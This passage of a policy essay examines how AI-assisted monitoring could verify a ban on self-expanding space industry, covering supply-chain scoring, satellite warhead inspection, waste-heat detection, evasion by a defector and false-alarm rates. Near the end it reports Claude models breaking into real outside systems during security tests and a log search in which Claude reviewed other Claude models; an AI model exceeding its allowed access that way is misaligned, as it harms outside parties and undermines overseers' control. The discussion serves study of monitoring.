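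Next comes a score. For each trace, the system estimates how much more often a forbidden programme would leave it than a lawful one, and updates the odds of a violation:

new odds = old odds × (share of violators leaving the trace ÷ share of lawful programmes leaving it).

If bulk orders of bearings are ten times as common among violators, and furnace tests in a vacuum five times as common, the two together raise the odds fiftyfold. Tank farms are about equally common in both groups and so change nothing. The multiplication is valid only for independent traces, and a purchase order and a customs form for the same crate are really one piece of evidence. (Even a fiftyfold increase can leave most alarms false when violations are rare.)

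Nobody knows these ratios, because there are not yet any examples of forbidden factories on Mars to train a model on. Nuclear inspectors have a milder form of this problem. Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*, explain that no ready-made models exist for the objects inspectors care about, and that normal activity varies from plant to plant. They train a small classifier for each camera on top of a general vision model. The software selects the images whose labels would improve the classifier most, an inspector labels them, and the software applies those labels to similar images. The nuclear inspectorates have tried the tool in a validation campaign.

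A space monitor could do the same, learning what is normal at each declared site and flagging departures from it. This would check a programme against its own declaration, which is more feasible than recognising a kind of violation nobody has seen. The obvious way to evade such checks is to declare so broadly that almost anything bought later fits the description.

Last, the system directs sensors to look again. It might order a sharper image of the new hall, or a thermal image at night to see whether the furnaces are running. Skylight, a ship-tracking service, already offers something like this. In August 2026, according to its *Release notes*, it added a way to order new images from the satellites of Vantor, an imagery company. Once the new observation arrives, the monitoring system updates its score, and a person decides whether to take the case further.

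### What existing systems have found

The largest public trial of several of these steps took place at sea. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) compared two petabytes of satellite images from 2017 to 2021 with 53 billion positions that ships had broadcast through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The images covered more than 15 per cent of the ocean, where over three quarters of industrial activity takes place. The study relied mostly on radar, which works at night and through cloud. One neural network found objects and estimated their length, a second classified fixed structures as oil platforms, wind turbines or other structures, and a third separated fishing vessels from other ships. The researchers counted any detected vessel without a matching broadcast as untracked.

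Between 72 and 76 per cent of industrial fishing vessels were untracked, compared with 21 to 30 per cent of transport and energy vessels. From 2017 to 2019, the densest fishing in the world was off the western side of the Korean Peninsula, in an area with little previously mapped activity. It peaked each May, while China's own waters were closed to fishing. Being untracked isn't a crime in itself, since many countries don't require every vessel to broadcast its position, but patrols could use the comparison to decide where to look.

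The system found over 90 per cent of vessels at least 50 metres long and over 70 per cent of those 25 metres long, but it missed most objects shorter than about 15 metres. Better sensors have since lowered that limit. Adding optical images nearly tripled the number of vessels Global Fishing Watch could detect, according to *Message from the CEO*, the introduction to its annual report for 2025. Sharper images from the company Planet show boats only 5 metres long, but they cover just 2 million square kilometres of coastal water each day. Global Fishing Watch now has 45 million vessel detections in total, according to its *In landmark year for ocean transparency*. Skylight's models find more than 1.3 million vessels a month, according to the platform's *With AI and Advanced Technology, Implementing the High Seas Treaty*.

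By the end of 2025, Global Fishing Watch's analysts had completed over 40,000 reviews of individual vessels, which contributed to more than 400 sanctions or penalties. In Chile, they identified 43 vessels that might have fished for toothfish before the 2024 season opened. The fisheries service issued 21 fines, and afterwards all the monitored vessels appeared to obey the closure. These results are encouraging for distributed enforcement, but Chile was policing its own fishery and didn't need a rival power's agreement.

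Two studies of marine reserves, both published in *Science* in 2025, illustrate how much monitoring results can depend on the rule being checked. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Satellites show that strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing* describes research led by the economist Jennifer Raynor on 1,380 reserves that ban industrial fishing. In the 455 that satellites imaged most often, radar found on average one vessel per 20,000 square kilometres. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues, 2025) reports industrial fishing in 47 per cent of coastal reserves worldwide. This second study covered later years and sorted reserves by management category, while Raynor's team selected those with a legal ban, which probably explains part of the difference. Both teams used satellite images and ship broadcasts, yet a reader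 could cite one study to show that bans work and the other to show that boats ignore protection. A vague limit on space industry would invite similar disputes, and far more would be at stake.

Ships are also easy to monitor, because a trawler's presence in a closed area is itself the violation and a satellite can photograph it. Supplies for a launch are harder to monitor, because whether a crate of bearings violates a limit depends on what someone intends to do with it on Mars.

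Nuclear safeguards resemble that problem more closely, because the same plant can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running, checked more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. A small team could study that many images, about 15 per state, without AI, but the cameras produce far more material.

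AI therefore does fairly modest work at the agency. IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, the report of a workshop held in January 2025, says that AI finds and ranks relevant open-source information and reviews surveillance footage. The workshop concluded that AI "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions". Models have improved a great deal since then, but better models don't settle whether AI should recommend conclusions, because that question is about who is entitled to accuse a state. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, says the agency also uses machine learning on satellite images and scientific papers to check whether states have declared everything they should, and warns that AI can fake such images.

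IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) announces an AI initiative called SGAi and a shared data platform called SGLake, which would bring records from many sources into one place. The agency also seeks outside help analysing radar and thermal images. Such development depends heavily on voluntary contributions, because the regular budget goes mostly to core work such as inspections. A space monitor that relied on such contributions would have trouble keeping up with a well-funded violator.

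Independent analysts have had some success in monitoring secretive states. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) recounts how open-source researchers found 320 new missile silos in 2021 in China, which had long kept only a couple of hundred nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists later argued that government and commercial imagery could partly make up for lost on-site inspections as New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, neared its end, according to Defense Daily's *Remote Sensing Could Help Fill Void In On-Site Nuclear Inspections, FAS Says*. But photographs don't show whether a closed silo holds a missile or what is inside a closed payload hall.

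AI also helps operators track objects in orbit. *Visionary Versus Reactionary* (Bratu and Azcárate Ortega, 2025) describes machine learning that could give early warning when a nearby satellite manoeuvres unexpectedly. *AI in Outer Space* (Bharadwaj and Azcárate Ortega, 2026) discusses systems under development that predict collisions and plan how to avoid them. Azcárate Ortega worries most that nobody can fully explain how such a system reached its answer, which creates suspicion in a field where states already hide a lot. These tools deal with what a spacecraft does after launch and can reveal little about what is inside it before launch.

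### The smallest facility that matters

Proposals to limit AI development by treaty raise a similar problem, which researchers have studied in more detail. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three tasks: ensuring that monitored chips are used within the rules, tracking new chips from the factory to a monitored site, and finding hidden chips. They conclude that finding hidden chips fails first, because this gets harder as the smallest dangerous facility shrinks.

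Cooling equipment makes large data centres easier to spot than small ones. A data centre with 10,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, draws about 10 megawatts. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which looks out of place on a building of some 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 chips, air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets are more common. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioners. Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. This was one small test, and intelligence agencies may do better, but deliberate concealment would make detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips with full confidence.

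Sales records can reveal more than photographs, but they don't always show where goods end up. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 per cent of the chips. A space monitor might likewise learn who bought a shipment of bearings without learning which building it went to.

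For space restraint, the equivalent of the smallest data centre is the lightest cargo that could grow into an independent industry. If that cargo weighs 500 tonnes, the conservative figure in Armstrong and Sandberg's study, a violator would need several heavy launches and a correspondingly large supply chain. If it weighs one tonne, the parts could come from ordinary suppliers and the finished machine could travel as one item in a lawful shipment. Advances in compact manufacturing would therefore make violations harder to detect, even if the monitor's sensors stayed just as good.

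Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about tracking new chips, because so few firms can make them. One company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines, three make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC fabricates almost all the advanced processors. Inspectors who follow every chip from those factories don't need to find small clusters later. Space programmes have a similar bottleneck, because even an expedition built in a small factory needs a heavy rocket and one of the few sites that can launch one. Tracking misses whatever a party stockpiled before signing, so the monitor would still have to search for old stock when the rule came into force.

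Research is harder to detect than hardware. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) examines 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden AI research and cites evidence that about half of the innovations behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a serious project would eventually have to use more computing power and become easier to detect. Similarly, the designer of a self-expanding factory would eventually have to get the furnaces and robots working together in a real building.

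Human researchers are also relatively easy to watch. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of them matter for frontier AI, few enough to follow through employment records and interviews. AI systems that do research are much harder to detect, because anyone with their files can copy them and run them on hidden chips. Once such systems can design space hardware, job adverts and scientists who stop publishing will no longer be useful clues.

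Scher expects whistleblowers and traditional intelligence work to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects, and neither depends on AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A similar reward for engineers who reported a secret Mars factory would be cheap compared with a satellite network, though it would work less well at a company with very few engineers.

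### Where supply-chain monitoring fails

The most familiar difficulty is dual-use parts, which have both permitted and forbidden uses. Nearly everything bound for an off-world factory could also be used in mines, chip plants or lawful spacecraft. Nuclear monitors dealt with this problem by concentrating on the production of enriched uranium and plutonium, which takes large installations or gives off detectable emissions. They paid less attention to weapon assembly, which can happen in a small laboratory. Allison and Herzog worry that 3D printing and computer-controlled machining are now making less of a weapons programme visible. Space industry has no material as distinctive as enriched uranium, though chip factories built for use beyond Earth might be the closest equivalent.

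Vertically integrated firms make most of their own parts, so they leave fewer purchase records. SpaceX builds its own engines, rockets and satellites, and many of its flights carry its own cargo, so those flights have no outside customer whose contract a monitor could read. The remedy is to put monitors inside the firm. The United States has stationed resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978, and Scher suggests that AI could review a company's code and documents and report only what is relevant to compliance, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the review covered everything and that nobody had tricked or sabotaged the reviewing model. Whoever held the results would also know a great deal about the company.

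Satellites can observe a site without the government's permission, but aircraft flights over it, electricity records and customs data usually require the government's cooperation. The monitor would therefore have less evidence about secretive states, which others distrust most, than about open societies. A government could also plant false records. If the monitor learned what was normal from a state's own documents, the state could slightly inflate its recorded orders for years so that a real increase would not be flagged.

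AI-run factories could remove much of the remaining evidence. A supply-chain monitor looks for purchases between industries, like those in Binder's tables. If one automated complex did the work of many industries, those purchases would become movements of goods between its own buildings. The complex would still take in ore, power and perhaps chips from outside, and it would give off a lot of heat, but the same would be true of any lawful factory of that size. Automated factories keep detailed logs, and people object less to intensive monitoring of machines than of employees. But the logs would help only if the owner let inspectors see them and could not rewrite them first.

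The violator's tools may also improve faster than the monitor's. Allison and Herzog describe the race with a simple index,

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t),

where P is the ability to evade detection and D the ability to detect. They start P at 20 and D at 50, so the index begins at −30 and detectors have the advantage. P then follows an S-shaped curve, rising quickly because companies improve general-purpose AI for commercial reasons. D rises in jumps, usually after a crisis. The discovery in 1991 that inspectors had largely missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, for example, led to stronger inspection powers. The numbers are illustrative, and Allison and Herzog don't offer the index as a forecast. But waiting for a crisis would be a poor way to improve a space monitor, because the first large failure might already be past the point of no return.

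The political scientist Vipin Narang distinguishes between states that hide a weapons programme, states that sprint openly for a bomb, and states that hedge by building up lawful capacity while putting off the decision. AI monitoring would help most against hiding. A sprinting state isn't trying to conceal anything, so monitoring could only show how fast it was progressing. Hedging is probably the most attractive choice for a large space power, which could openly build rockets, robot factories and propellant plants for permitted missions and decide later what to send. Monitors would find no violation in its supply chain until it loaded a forbidden cargo.

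## Inspecting spacecraft and finding industry away from Earth

Outsiders can usually track a ship for a while after launch, but they can't see what it carries. Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for inspecting ships bound for a forbidden settlement. The closest work concerns nuclear weapons in Earth orbit, which the Outer Space Treaty bans without giving its parties a way to check for them.

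### Checking one satellite

The treaty lacks inspections partly because both superpowers preferred it that way. Porteous (2025), in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*, recounts that President Kennedy's advisers at first unanimously opposed any ban on weapons in space. They feared that foreign inspectors would learn about America's secret spy satellites, and they had no instrument that could find a warhead in orbit. Kennedy overruled them in 1962 and asked what the United States could detect on its own. The Soviet Union was also wary of inspectors, and its foreign minister publicly proposed a ban soon after an American official said Washington would not insist on inspections. One adviser thought there would be reason to worry if 100 to 500 objects appeared in orbit, and governments now track more than 48,600.

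Porteous thinks the remaining obstacles are political, and wants agreed rules for approaching satellites, advance notice of nuclear-powered spacecraft, and sensors that reveal only whether a warhead is present. In an earlier Stanford University thesis, Porteous proposed measuring the radioactivity around a suspect satellite. Physics World's *Satellite-based sensor system designed to detect nuclear weapons in space* points out that natural radiation in space would probably mask the signal, and that an inspector would have to come so close that the owner might consider it an attack.

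In *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons*, Danagoulian (2025) proposes using natural radiation to detect thermonuclear weapons in orbit. The Earth's magnetic field traps fast protons in the inner Van Allen belt. When they hit the heavy uranium case of a thermonuclear weapon, they knock out many neutrons, while the aluminium and plastics of an ordinary satellite give off very few. In simulations, a detector about the size of a large encyclopedia, flying 4 kilometres away, would find an unshielded weapon in about a week with a probability above 99 per cent. Ten such detectors would need 15 hours. Danagoulian chose 4 kilometres because satellites have already passed that close without causing a serious political crisis.

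The method needs many protons, so it suits orbits about 2,000 kilometres up, such as that of Kosmos 2553, a Russian satellite that American officials suspect of testing parts for a nuclear weapon. Shielding might weaken the signal, and lead or tungsten would also produce neutrons. Danagoulian told MIT that a working check would put pressure on governments, because "they know if they try to violate it, we will find out".

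### Searching a whole constellation

A government could hide a warhead among thousands of similar satellites. In *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, Huber (2026) works out how to search Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, which had 7,852 satellites in steady operation in March 2026. Huber chose Starlink because it is the largest constellation in orbit. Chinese military analysts regard it as a military system, and Huber argues that checking only a few suspicious satellites would not satisfy China or Russia.

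Starlink flies below the densest part of the proton belt, so an inspector has to produce its own radiation. A laser pulse accelerates electrons to nearly the speed of light over about 10 centimetres. Another pulse hits the electrons head-on, and some of its light bounces back as a narrow beam of gamma rays with energies of up to about 16 million electronvolts. The gamma rays split some of the uranium or plutonium nuclei in a warhead, releasing neutrons, and the inspector counts the neutrons that reach its detector.

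The timing and speed of returning particles help to distinguish a warhead from a harmless satellite. From a kilometre away, gamma rays that bounce off the target return within about 7 microseconds, while a typical fission neutron takes about 50, so inspectors can exclude the initial flash of gamma rays. The explosives around a warhead's core slow many of the neutrons, whereas an ordinary satellite gives off hardly any slow ones. If the result is unclear, an inspector can come closer and look for gamma rays that persist for up to a millisecond, a sign of a chain reaction that a plain lump of uranium doesn't produce.

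Some of Huber's inspectors would fly alongside a satellite, up to 1.8 kilometres away, and keep the beam on it for about six minutes. Others would cross its path at around 9 kilometres per second and have less than a second to measure it. To compensate, the fastest-firing version pulses its beam a hundred times as often and uses a detector ten times as large. Both would detect a warhead nine times out of ten, with one false alarm per thousand satellites, and would expose the satellite to about 1 per cent or less of the radiation it receives naturally in five years.

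In the simulations, 69 inspectors flying alongside their targets could check every satellite in just under five years. Four fly-by platforms with 16 of the slower inspectors could do the same. A smaller fleet could check a random sample, and the chance of discovery would then be roughly

1 − (1 − f × κ)^D,

where f is the fraction of satellites inspected, κ is the chance of recognising a warhead during an inspection, and D is the number of warheads. With a tenth of the satellites inspected and κ at 0.9, each warhead has a 9 per cent chance of discovery and a 91 per cent chance of escaping. All five out of five escape with probability 0.91^5, or about 0.624. The chance of finding at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.9)^5, or about 0.376, which Huber gives as 37 per cent.

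| Share inspected in five years | Inspectors flying alongside | Chance of finding a lone warhead | Chance of finding at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 10–14 | 2.3% | 10.7% |
| 10% | 16–21 | 9.0% | 37.6% |
| 20% | 24–28 | 18.0% | 62.9% |
| 100% | 69 | 90% | over 99.9% |

A single manoeuvring fly-by platform could also cover almost the whole 10 per cent sample. Huber suggests that a 37 per cent risk may be enough to deter a government, but it offers everyone else much less reassurance. If every number of warheads seemed equally likely before the search, finding nothing in a 10 per cent sample would give only 43 per cent confidence that there were five or fewer.

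All of this assumes that the satellites' owner cooperates. Huber calls it "trivial" for a satellite to evade an inspecting satellite that tries to fly alongside, and ordinary collision avoidance would disrupt close fly-bys. A treaty would have to set an annual quota of inspections, require satellites to hold their orbits beforehand, limit the radiation dose, and set rules for approaching a satellite, breaking off the approach and following up an alarm. Inspectors on the ground would probably have to examine the inspecting satellites too, because owners would not want an unknown device with a particle accelerator flying past their spacecraft.

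The equipment doesn't exist yet either. Laboratories have separately achieved roughly the beam energy and electric charge that Huber's proposal requires, but expecting both together is somewhat optimistic. Nobody has flown a laser of this kind at the required pulse rate.

### From warheads to settlements

The sampling formula applies to any forbidden item among many that look alike, but someone breaking a settlement ban might need to hide only one. If a single machine could grow into an industry, the monitor would have to inspect nearly all the cargo, because inspecting a tenth of it would catch the machine only about one time in eleven. That may be feasible, because few ships leave Earth orbit. Even a 1,000-tonne delivery to Mars would need only about ten departures, and each ship would first have to wait in orbit for its tankers.

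Recognising the cargo is much harder. Uranium responds to Huber's beam differently from aluminium, but a lathe for a forbidden workshop is the same as one for a lawful mine. The beam might find reactor fuel, but a research station could have a good reason to carry that. Danagoulian suggests that protons in the Van Allen belt might also make something like an X-ray picture of a satellite. Such a picture could expose a false cargo list, but not what the owner meant to do with the machines.

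Enforcement would therefore have to rely mainly on inspection before launch. Huber thinks inspection before launch would save effort even in the search for warheads, because 11 of the 69 inspectors serve just 67 satellites in awkward orbits. Secrecy is also less of an obstacle than in the 1960s, because 5 per cent of launch attempts now carry reconnaissance satellites, compared with 40 per cent in the year before the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature. Inspectors could examine a ship on the ground and seal its hold, and satellites could then watch for anyone adding cargo in orbit.

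Secure World Foundation's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026) also recommends combining methods, including launch-site inspections, radiation sensors, commercial tracking data and "pattern-of-life analysis", which compares a satellite's behaviour with what is normal for it. Its experts doubt that any single method would be enough.

Huber's five-year search suits a warhead that stays in orbit and doesn't multiply. An industry that doubled every year would grow 32-fold in the same period. The search is also easier in Earth orbit, where satellites cross one another's paths repeatedly, so four platforms that do little more than hold their orbits can reach 97 per cent of Starlink. An inspector sent after a ship bound for Mars would need to match its course, and might not get another chance if it missed.

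### Losing track near the Moon

In March 2015, an asteroid survey found an unknown object orbiting the Earth. Bill Gray, who writes orbit software used by astronomers, took it for the upper stage of a SpaceX rocket that had launched the DSCOVR weather satellite a month earlier. The object had passed the Moon two days after that launch, so the guess was reasonable, and it was accepted for almost seven years. By early 2022, Gray and others had worked out that the object would hit the Moon on 4 March.

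Three weeks before the impact, Jon Giorgini of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory noticed that DSCOVR's route had not gone particularly close to the Moon. Gray checked again and concluded that the object was the booster from China's Chang'e 5-T1 mission of October 2014. Other researchers traced the object's path backwards and found that it left the Earth within a window of under three minutes in that rocket's published flight plan. The object's reddish colour also matched another Chinese stage better than a SpaceX one. China's foreign ministry denied the connection, but Project Pluto's *Impact crater from Chang'e 5-T1 booster found on moon*, Gray's own account, suggests that the ministry had confused the mission with the later Chang'e 5.

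The mistake hardly affected the forecast. The object struck the far side of the Moon about 7.5 kilometres from one predicted spot and left a double crater, which suggests extra mass at the front of the booster. So observers can know where an object is going without knowing who launched it or everything it carries. Fortune (2022) quotes Gray's suspicion that nobody, including SpaceX, knew where the real DSCOVR stage was. *Assessment of the 5 August 2026 Falcon 9 Upper-Stage Lunar Impact* (2026) still describes the object that struck in 2022 as of uncertain origin.

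The SpaceX stage that hit the Moon in August 2026 was easier to identify, because its catalogue entry linked it to the January 2025 launch of two lunar landers. *Observational planning for the 2026 August 5 Falcon 9 Upper Stage* (Fernando, Heldmann and colleagues, 2026) gave the place and minute of the impact in advance. A sighting could not be guaranteed, even with a 4-tonne object hitting the near side at 2.4 kilometres per second, because nobody had ever recorded an impact flash on the sunlit part of the Moon. A soft landing would be even harder to notice from Earth. The obvious remedy is to track every ship from launch, so that nobody has to identify it years later.

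Monitoring space expansion would require better coverage than exists. Secure World Foundation (2024) judged that no state had a comprehensive picture of objects in space. Cislunar space, the region between the Earth and the Moon and around the Moon, is especially difficult to monitor because objects there are distant, faint and often lost in moonlight. *Concurrent Space-Based Observer Placement and Scheduling for Cislunar Space Domain Awareness* (2026) calls observers on the ground ineffective for this task and plans where to put telescopes in space instead. A single radar sensor would cover little of the roughly 384,000 kilometres between the Earth and the Moon. *CisLunarSense* (2026) calculates that a radio sensor on a station near the Moon could detect a one-metre object 97 kilometres away, but interference and losses typical of ground equipment would cut that to 12 kilometres.

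The American military is planning its first group of cislunar satellites to fill what Aviation Week's *U.S. Space Force Begins Charting Military Presence in Cislunar Space* (2026) calls a growing blind spot. Aviation Week's *AFRL Cislunar Space Tracking Prototype Due To Launch In Mid-’27* (2026) reports that a prototype is due to launch in mid-2027. Such satellites could detect much more, but other governments would still depend on what the United States chose to share.

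Farther out, asteroid surveys are the main source of information. Astronomers know of more than 42,000 near-Earth asteroids, but *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) explains that surveys are much less complete for asteroids under about 300 metres across, and a cargo spacecraft is far smaller. Telescopes on the ground also can't look close to the Sun, where solar-powered industry could grow fastest.

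### Looking for waste heat

A factory eventually turns almost all the energy it uses into heat. In a vacuum it can lose that heat only by radiating it or warming the ground beneath, so a large plant should make its surroundings glow in the infrared. How visible the plant is depends on how much heat the asteroid or planet already gives off.

At Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, so an asteroid 1 kilometre wide, with a disc of about 785,000 square metres, intercepts roughly 1.1 gigawatts. A dark asteroid absorbs about nine tenths of that and re-emits it as heat. An industrial plant that released 1 gigawatt of heat would therefore roughly double the asteroid's heat output and raise its average surface temperature by about a fifth on the absolute scale, or some 50 degrees Celsius. On an asteroid 10 kilometres wide, which has a hundred times the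 area, the same plant would add only about 1 per cent to the heat output and warm the surface by less than a degree.

The industry would have to grow a hundredfold, or about 6.6 doublings, to double the larger asteroid's heat. If it doubled every year, choosing the larger asteroid would shorten other states' warning by more than six years.

The example assumes a nuclear plant, or solar panels that extend well beyond the asteroid's outline. Panels lying on the surface would add almost nothing to the asteroid's total heat, because they use sunlight that would have warmed the rock anyway. Sunlight in the middle of the asteroid belt is about seven times weaker than near Earth, so a 1-gigawatt reactor there would give off nearly eight times as much heat as a 1-kilometre asteroid, although both would be fainter from Earth because of the greater distance.

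Infrared surveys already measure asteroids' heat, mainly to estimate their size. NASA's NEOWISE telescope did this until 2024, typically getting diameters right to within about 10 per cent. Heat output rises with the square of the diameter, so that means an error of around 20 per cent in heat. Such a survey could detect a doubling of an asteroid's heat but not a 1 per cent increase. If nobody had measured the asteroid before the doubling, astronomers might mistake it for a darker rock about 1.4 times as wide. Measurements made before anyone builds industry in space would therefore be valuable later.

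NASA plans to launch a successor, NEO Surveyor, later this decade. It will observe in two infrared bands, which should help distinguish hot machinery from rock warmed by the Sun, because the machinery glows at shorter wavelengths. It will also observe to within about 45 degrees of the Sun, much closer than telescopes on the ground usually can. But an object that stays within about 0.7 times Earth's distance from the Sun never appears more than 45 degrees from it. The telescope therefore would not see industry near Mercury's orbit, where the fastest growth that Armstrong and Sandberg describe begins.

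Measuring the total heat from the Moon or Mars would not reveal an industrial plant, because each gives off more than 10 million gigawatts. A thermal camera in orbit could find a local hot spot instead. On the Moon's night side, where the surface cools to around minus 170 degrees Celsius, a 1-gigawatt plant would release as much heat as about 180 square kilometres of ground.

### What AI could do with the data

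AI could do some of the monitoring by sorting through images. *Quadratic shift-and-stack for Ground-Based Optical Detection of Faint Cislunar Objects* (2026) describes a way to find objects too faint to show up in a single exposure. Software shifts a series of images along a path the object might have taken, then adds them together. If the path is right, the object's light builds up in one place. The software must try many paths, which produces false spots that a trained classifier could help discard. AI could also compare each asteroid's heat with every earlier measurement, allowing for distance, rotation and viewing angle, and pick out the few that had become warmer than expected.

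Unexplained manoeuvres are another clue, but ordinary ones are common. Huber cites a count of 148,696 collision-avoidance manoeuvres by Starlink satellites in six months of 2025. Software could match most of these with a known close approach and flag the rest. In deep space, it would compare an object's position with the path that gravity predicts. It would also have to model small natural forces well, or it could mistake an error in the predicted path for a secret engine burn. When researchers reconstructed the flight of the 2014 Chinese booster, leaving out the faint pressure of sunlight shifted its calculated departure from Earth by two and a half hours.

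AI could also plan the inspectors' routes. Routing them among thousands of moving satellites is a version of the travelling salesman problem, in which the number of possible routes grows too fast to check them all. Huber's program plans one leg at a time, balancing fuel against time, and Huber acknowledges that better algorithms might reduce the number of inspectors needed. Both Huber and Danagoulian have already used AI for a simpler task, writing code for their studies.

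Running more of this software aboard spacecraft would let them react faster. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega warn that the powerful processors needed for advanced AI could not yet withstand enough radiation to work reliably in space. They also warn that a system that keeps learning may behave unexpectedly and accidentally escalate a conflict. A monitor can avoid most of this risk by analysing its data on Earth, because industry that takes months to double rarely requires a decision within seconds, although a spacecraft about to collide with the object it is inspecting does.

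### How a defector could hide

Burying a factory would hide it from cameras, and the rock could also absorb its heat for a while. A 1-gigawatt plant could store a year's waste heat by warming a cube of rock roughly half a kilometre on each side by 100 degrees. A 1-kilometre asteroid could absorb three or four years' worth, and a 10-kilometre one thousands of years' worth. But rock conducts heat slowly, so the builders would have to run pipes through the whole volume, which would be a huge project. Burial is therefore more plausible for a small early factory, which is also when the monitor most needs to find it.

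A defector could also spread its industry across small sites. Ten 100-megawatt plants on ten 1-kilometre asteroids would each add about 10 per cent to the local heat, which is within the measurement error of a survey like NEOWISE. Random inspections would be more likely to find one of many sites. If each had a 9 per cent chance of discovery, the sampling formula gives a 61 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. But visiting a tenth of the known near-Earth asteroids would take more than 4,000 trips, so inspectors would need a clue about where to go. Ships carrying parts between sites might provide one, unless each site could make nearly everything itself.

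Prohibited industry would probably be easiest to disguise as a lawful mine. A mine would have a good reason to run furnaces, receive cargo and give off a gigawatt of heat, and surveys would list it as a known source. The monitor would have to compare the mine's declared power with its measured heat, and the material it dug up with the metal it shipped out. A mine that kept a large share of its metal might be making machines for itself. Its operator could blame low shipments on poor ore or a stockpile awaiting transport, and either explanation would be hard to disprove with remote sensors.

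Other states could ask to visit the mine under Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty, but they would have to give notice, and reaching an asteroid can take years. The operator would have plenty of time to move or dismantle the evidence. Cameras and power meters fitted before the mine opened would make this much harder, provided the operator could not tamper with them.

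## Turning an alarm into a finding others accept

Suppose the monitor flags an asteroid mine because it ships out much less metal than it digs up. The alarm means only that the mine's records and heat resemble a forbidden factory's more than those of most lawful mines do. A finding has to show that a particular party broke a particular rule. It also has to rule out innocent explanations, hold up against the operator's reply, and convince governments that distrust whoever built the monitor. Even with nobody trying to fool them, astronomers took one stray rocket stage for SpaceX's for almost seven years before anyone checked its route properly.

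### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate monitor would raise mostly false alarms, because violations would be so rare. As an illustration, suppose it screens 100,000 sites and missions a year, of which two are real violations. It detects 95 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of lawful activity. In an average year that gives

true alarms = 2 × 0.95 = 1.9

false alarms = 99,998 × 0.001 ≈ 100.

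Only about one alarm in 54 is real, so a government that acted on all of them would punish more than 50 innocent parties for every guilty one.

Two alarms a week are few enough for people to examine, though, and a second check would remove most of the false ones. Suppose a separate team with different data confirms 90 per cent of the real violations and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the false alarms. The team would then confirm about 1.7 true alarms and one false alarm a year, so the chance that a confirmed alarm is real would rise to about 63 per cent. A third check as good as the second would raise it above 99 per cent.

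Each check also discards some real violations. If there are two violations a year, two checks together would catch 85.5 per cent and miss about one every three and a half years, while three would catch 77 per cent and miss about one every two years. A site missed one year may be easier to catch the next, when it is larger, but by then there is less time to stop it.

Alarms also become less credible as cheating becomes rarer. If somebody cheated only once a decade, the same two checks would still let through one false alarm a year, and only about 8 per cent of the alarms that passed both would be real. After years of a successful ban, governments would therefore be used to dismissing alarms.

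The AI company Anthropic ran this kind of search on its own records after some of its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 481 million records of model activity. A first stage flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious, so a simple filter followed by a closer look can find very rare events.

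An earlier search of about 141,000 records had missed one of the four. The search had overlooked a batch of tests with internet access, so the model reviewing the records may not have misjudged anything. Staff found the batch while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Similarly, a monitor's detection rate applies only to the sites on its list.

### When both checks make the same mistake

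The 63 per cent figure depends on the two checks making errors independently. Two AI systems trained on the same images might both mistake a dark asteroid for an artificially heated one, and two that use the same customs database would both repeat any error in it.

Suppose the two checks share a flaw that causes some of the first check's false alarms, so the second check always confirms those alarms. It handles the other false alarms as before.

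| False alarms caused by a shared flaw | False alarms left after both checks | Chance that a surviving alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 46% |
| 1 in 10 | 11 | 14% |
| Half | 51 | 3% |
| All | 100 | 2% |

If even one false alarm in ten has a cause that also fools the second check, that check is far less useful than its error rate alone would lead people to expect. A vote among several monitors would have the same weakness.

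Buying the second model from another company might not help much, because developers train their models on a lot of the same public data. Using different physical evidence is a safer way to get an independent check, because a heat measurement and a shipping record are rarely wrong for the same reason. The second team should also reach its answer before it sees the first team's. In Anthropic's search, Claude was judging the conduct of other Claude models. If they shared a blind spot about what counts as serious, a bigger search of the same kind would not have exposed it.

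### Acting early or waiting for certainty

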